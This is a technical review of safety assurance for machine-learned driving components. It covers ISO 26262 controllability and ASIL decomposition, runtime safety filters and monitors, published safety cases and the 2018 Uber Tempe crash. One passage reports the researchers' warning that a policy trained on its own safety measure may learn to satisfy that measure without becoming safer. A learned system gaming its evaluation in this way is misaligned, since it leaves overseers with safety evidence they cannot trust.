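Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose extending controllability to vehicles without a driver. Three of them work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. They would add two ratings:

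- Transferability, from T0 (best) to T3, grades how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a fallback and reach a minimal-risk condition within the fault-tolerant time interval.
- Predictability, from P0 (best) to P3, grades how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour.

The combined controllability class is the T number, plus 1 for P2 or 2 for P3, up to 3. A filter could affect both the T and P ratings. It may give the vehicle a dependable fallback, but a switching filter that brakes in jolts could confuse the driver behind.

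With a T1 fallback and P0 behaviour, the combined class for the pedestrian hazard would be C1. Using that class as the controllability rating would lower the sum from 10 to 8 and the level from ASIL D to ASIL B. The developer might then present the same fallback as the mechanism that satisfies the ASIL B goal. The fallback could then be built less rigorously because of a lower level that its own existence had justified.

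Shinde and colleagues prohibit this double counting unless the fallback's availability is part of the item definition and the developer can justify it for the hazardous event. They say that they do not propose relaxing any ASIL and that the new class only supplements the standard's own rating. But they also use the class as evidence for choosing the controllability rating in the table that determines the ASIL, so its practical effect is unclear.

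A developer has to state the faults, driving conditions and time limit behind each rating, and base the rating on the lower confidence bound of the fallback's success rate. If a fallback handles 29 injected faults without a failure, its success rate is above 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Handling 299 without a failure would raise the bound to 99 per cent. Those percentages would be respectable in a controllability rating for human drivers, but a filter that failed in one critical event out of 100 would still miss the target in the example.

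They also distinguish the fallback a vehicle was designed to have from the one it can achieve in a given scene. For example, a car designed to pull onto the shoulder may have to stop in its lane when the shoulder is blocked. They warn against training a policy on the same measure later used as safety evidence, because the policy may learn to satisfy the measure without becoming safer. The warning also applies to a margin function used first as a reward and then as a test score.

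### Splitting an ASIL between network and filter

A developer can assign the whole requirement to the filter or split it by ASIL decomposition. ISO 26262 permits three basic splits for ASIL D:

| Split | Network | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D and QM | QM | ASIL D |
| C and A | ASIL A | ASIL C |
| B and B | ASIL B | ASIL B |

The second and third rows require the network to meet an ASIL of its own. Salay and Czarnecki's scores for how many of the standard's methods still apply hardly changed from ASIL A to D, so a lower ASIL makes compliance only slightly easier. The first row is the most practical because the network needs only ordinary quality management, but the filter has to ensure safety whatever the network outputs.

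When a requirement is split between two elements, they must also be independent, which is stricter than freedom from interference. Freedom from interference excludes only cascading failures, in which one element disrupts another, for example when the network uses so much computing time that the filter runs late. Independence also excludes common-cause failures, in which a single event, such as a loss of power or a fault in a shared radar, disables both elements.

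Suppose a car approaches an obstacle a million times. The radar misses the obstacle in 100 approaches, and the network fails to respond to a detected obstacle in another 100. The filter uses the same radar, so it stops the car only in the second group. The filter therefore fails in half the cases where the car needs it, although the radar works 99.99 per cent of the time. If the filter had its own sensor, with the same miss rate but independent errors, the expected number of failures would fall from 100 to 0.02.

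Designers often claim more independence, or a better ASIL decomposition, than they demonstrate. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) pair an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor that they say could be verified to ASIL B. ISO 26262 would then require the AI component to meet ASIL B too, and they don't explain how it would do so.

A monitor for a pedestrian-detection network was tested in simulation. It checked that the network's confidence score for any pedestrian within 30 m was above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network violated this requirement 31 times. The monitor caught 29 of these and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 79 per cent.

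In the two cases the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest a new rule that compares the network's label with the true one. The true label is available in a simulator but not on the road, where closing this gap would take a second source of information about the object.

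Aslam and colleagues provide a second path, which groups lidar points into clusters and recognises vehicles and pedestrians by fixed rules about size and shape. The car switches to this path when a monitor detects an object unlike those in the training data. The fallback doesn't depend on the networks' training, but it uses the same lidar, so a dirty sensor could impair both.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) merges the paths much earlier. Separate encoders process the camera and lidar data, and the design then combines their outputs in one shared representation. That may help when a camera fails, but an error in the shared part affects everything after it. A wrong calibration would also misplace the lidar points that the system projects onto the camera image. Kirchner and colleagues present a concept without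 experiments and leave the verification of independence to future work.

Online verification, which the European research project UnCoVerCPS developed for automated vehicles and other systems, relies mainly on a checker for safety. Before a car carries out a manoeuvre, the checker computes where other road users could be under stated assumptions and approves the plan only if it avoids all those places. The planner could then be learned, but the checker, its traffic assumptions and the sensors that supply its object list would all have to support the safety goal at its full ASIL.

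### Safety arguments for learned components

Three published cases apply this kind of reasoning to complete components. Two use AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety argument in six stages, from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, by Borg and colleagues, presents the safety case for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system. When radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network classifies the object from a camera image as a pedestrian or not. Another check rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The car brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian and the image passes the check.

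The argument links each safety requirement to data, test results and simulated drives. All the images came from a simulator, so the evidence doesn't extend to real roads. The image check can prevent braking for something that isn't a pedestrian, but it can't make the car brake for a pedestrian the network has missed. This may be reasonable for driver assistance, since the driver is still responsible for braking, but a driverless car would need a different fallback for missed pedestrians.

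*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, which was written for supervised learning, to policies that learn by trial and error. It replaces the requirements for a fixed data set with requirements for the simulator, which has to match the real dynamics and cover the operating conditions. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see during development.

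Their example is a simulated delivery robot that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It should succeed in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in risky zones, and collide with an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. The results were:

| Test | Missions | Reached goal | Average steps in risky zones | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' own test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
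| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000 used to build the model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The robot met all three limits from random starts, but missed two of them when it started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to the training and test plans. The targeted tests were useful because the average over random starts did not show this weakness.

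Even the passing results are weaker than they look. With 602 successes in 1,000 missions, the true success rate could be only about 57 per cent. The zone limit applies to each mission, but the table reports an average across missions. If half the missions spent no time in a risky zone and the other half spent 32 steps there, the average would be 16 and half the missions would violate the limit. The model checker doesn't provide independent proof either, because its transition probabilities come from runs in the same simulator.

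The printed formulas also contain apparent slips. One requires a probability of at least 60 per cent for the state that the paper defines as a collision, and the reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward crashes. The reported behaviour suggests that the software did not follow the formulas as printed. In a real safety case, an assessor would still have to establish what the team had implemented, because the formulas are part of the evidence.

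In the third case, a network estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the network and ISO 26262 to the conventional parts, including a monitor that can block the network's output.

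They point out that some of the safety requirements still apply to the network unless the monitor catches all of its dangerous failures. Their monitor uses voltage and temperature, while the network also uses current. A faulty current sensor would therefore mislead only the network, but a faulty voltage sensor could mislead both.

To see how the network reacts to such faults, the researchers fixed single bits of its input values at 0 or 1. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current and then temperature. This is a problem for the monitor because it uses the same voltage input as the network. The size of an input error also did not reliably predict its effect on the estimate. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults changed the estimate least.

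Some faults appeared only in part of the battery's charge range. Fixing one voltage bit at 1 had no effect until the charge fell below about 44 per cent. The inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and for values from 0.5 up to 1 that bit is already 1. At a scaled voltage of 0.4 the bit is 0, and setting it to 1 turns the value into 1.6. A range check would catch this error but not a high-order bit fixed at 0, which produces a value close to zero and still inside the range.

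Skoglund and colleagues tested one trained network with data from discharging at 25 °C, although the hazard, overcharging, arises during charging. They have not yet evaluated the monitor. The case clearly divides responsibility between the two standards and provides useful evidence of the network's weaknesses, but it doesn't establish that the combination prevents overcharging.

### Production designs

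Car companies have begun to combine learned driving policies with conventional software. NVIDIA's announcements for the Mercedes-Benz CLA describe an end-to-end network that does most of the driving and a parallel conventional stack that provides guardrails. The conventional stack builds on Halos, NVIDIA's collection of safety hardware, software and services. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that another component checks whether the network is reliable enough for the current situation and, if not, hands over to the conventional stack.

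This component is critical. If it relies on the network's own confidence, it may leave the network in control when its output is wrong but its confidence is high. It works more like a safety filter if it checks the planned trajectory against separate measurements. The public descriptions aren't detailed enough to calculate how much credit it would receive in a safety case.

Outside bodies have assessed parts of NVIDIA's work, and each assessment covers something narrower than safe driving. According to the company's announcement in January 2025:

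- TÜV SÜD certified its engineering process for cybersecurity.
- Its operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conformed to ISO 26262 at ASIL D, with the certificate still pending.
- TÜV Rheinland assessed its driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems.
- The American accreditation body ANAB accredited its inspection laboratory.

An ASIL D operating system can help keep the network from interfering with the filter, which a safety argument needs, but it is not evidence that the network brakes for a pedestrian. The system in the CLA is driver assistance, so a person has to supervise it and can count towards controllability. In a driverless car, the same two stacks would have to meet the safety goal without that person.

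Mobileye, the company behind RSS, publishes more of its reasoning. It describes two perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each building its own picture of the surroundings. It also describes a way to combine a primary, a guardian and a fallback component. The primary produces an answer, such as the position of the lane, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's answer.

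The combination gives a wrong answer only if at least two of its three components fail together. If each fails independently with probability 0.001, the combined failure probability is about 3 in a million. If there is also a 0.0001 probability that heavy snow makes all three fail at once, the combined probability rises to about 100 in a million, more than thirty times as high. The logic is sound, but its benefit depends on separate evidence about common causes of failure.

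Researchers at the University of Warwick and one at Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving, have proposed a way to organise such evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) structures a safety case around claims, evidence and "defeaters", which are counterarguments that the developer must either answer or accept as remaining risks. For the braking filter, one defeater would be that the radar can miss the obstacle.

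The framework covers problems with people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment in each of three phases: requirements, testing and operation after release. Its researchers think end-to-end systems are difficult to justify by standards alone, because validated standards for them do not yet exist. This is milder than the 2017 advice against end-to-end learning, but the developer still has to supply the missing argument. A thorough template makes omissions easier to find, but it is not evidence that Wayve's cars are safe.

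### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator on board. The 2019 findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describe failures in both the specification and the fallback.

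Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's lane.

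A constraint on the distance to any object in the vehicle's path would still have needed a correct prediction of her path, though not the right label. The case therefore resembles those of the missed pedestrians in Yang and Wang's experiment. A monitor that relies on the perception system's classes and predictions will usually inherit their errors.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then suppress hard braking and steering for one second, to give it time to verify the danger and the operator time to take over. The engineers were concerned that false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, which it began to do 0.2 seconds before the impact.

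By a rough calculation, the delay increased the kinetic energy at impact about fivefold. At 43 mph (19.2 m/s), the vehicle needed about 26 m to stop with the 7 m/s² of braking that Uber allowed. It was about 22 m away when the system recognised the emergency, so it had already left the safe set. Immediate full braking would still have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up pressure. The actual impact speed was 39 mph.

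A specification must therefore count any time spent confirming a hazard against the fault-tolerant time interval. Its braking rule must also cover collisions the car can no longer avoid, because a yes-or-no collision score gives no reason to brake for them.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation disabled both whenever its driving system was in control. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequency and could have interfered with each other. Another was that the car's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three.

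The developers resolved the interference by disabling the factory system, which had provided redundancy. With separate radar frequencies and a rule that the stronger braking command takes priority, the factory system could have acted as a partly independent filter. After the crash, Uber made changes along these lines, keeping the Volvo functions active during automated driving and removing the one-second suppression.

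That left the operator as the only fallback on the night of the crash. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one some months earlier. The operator had been looking down at her phone for much of the drive and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. In a HARA, an attentive person at the wheel might have justified a C2 rating, but Uber had no effective way to ensure that the person stayed attentive.
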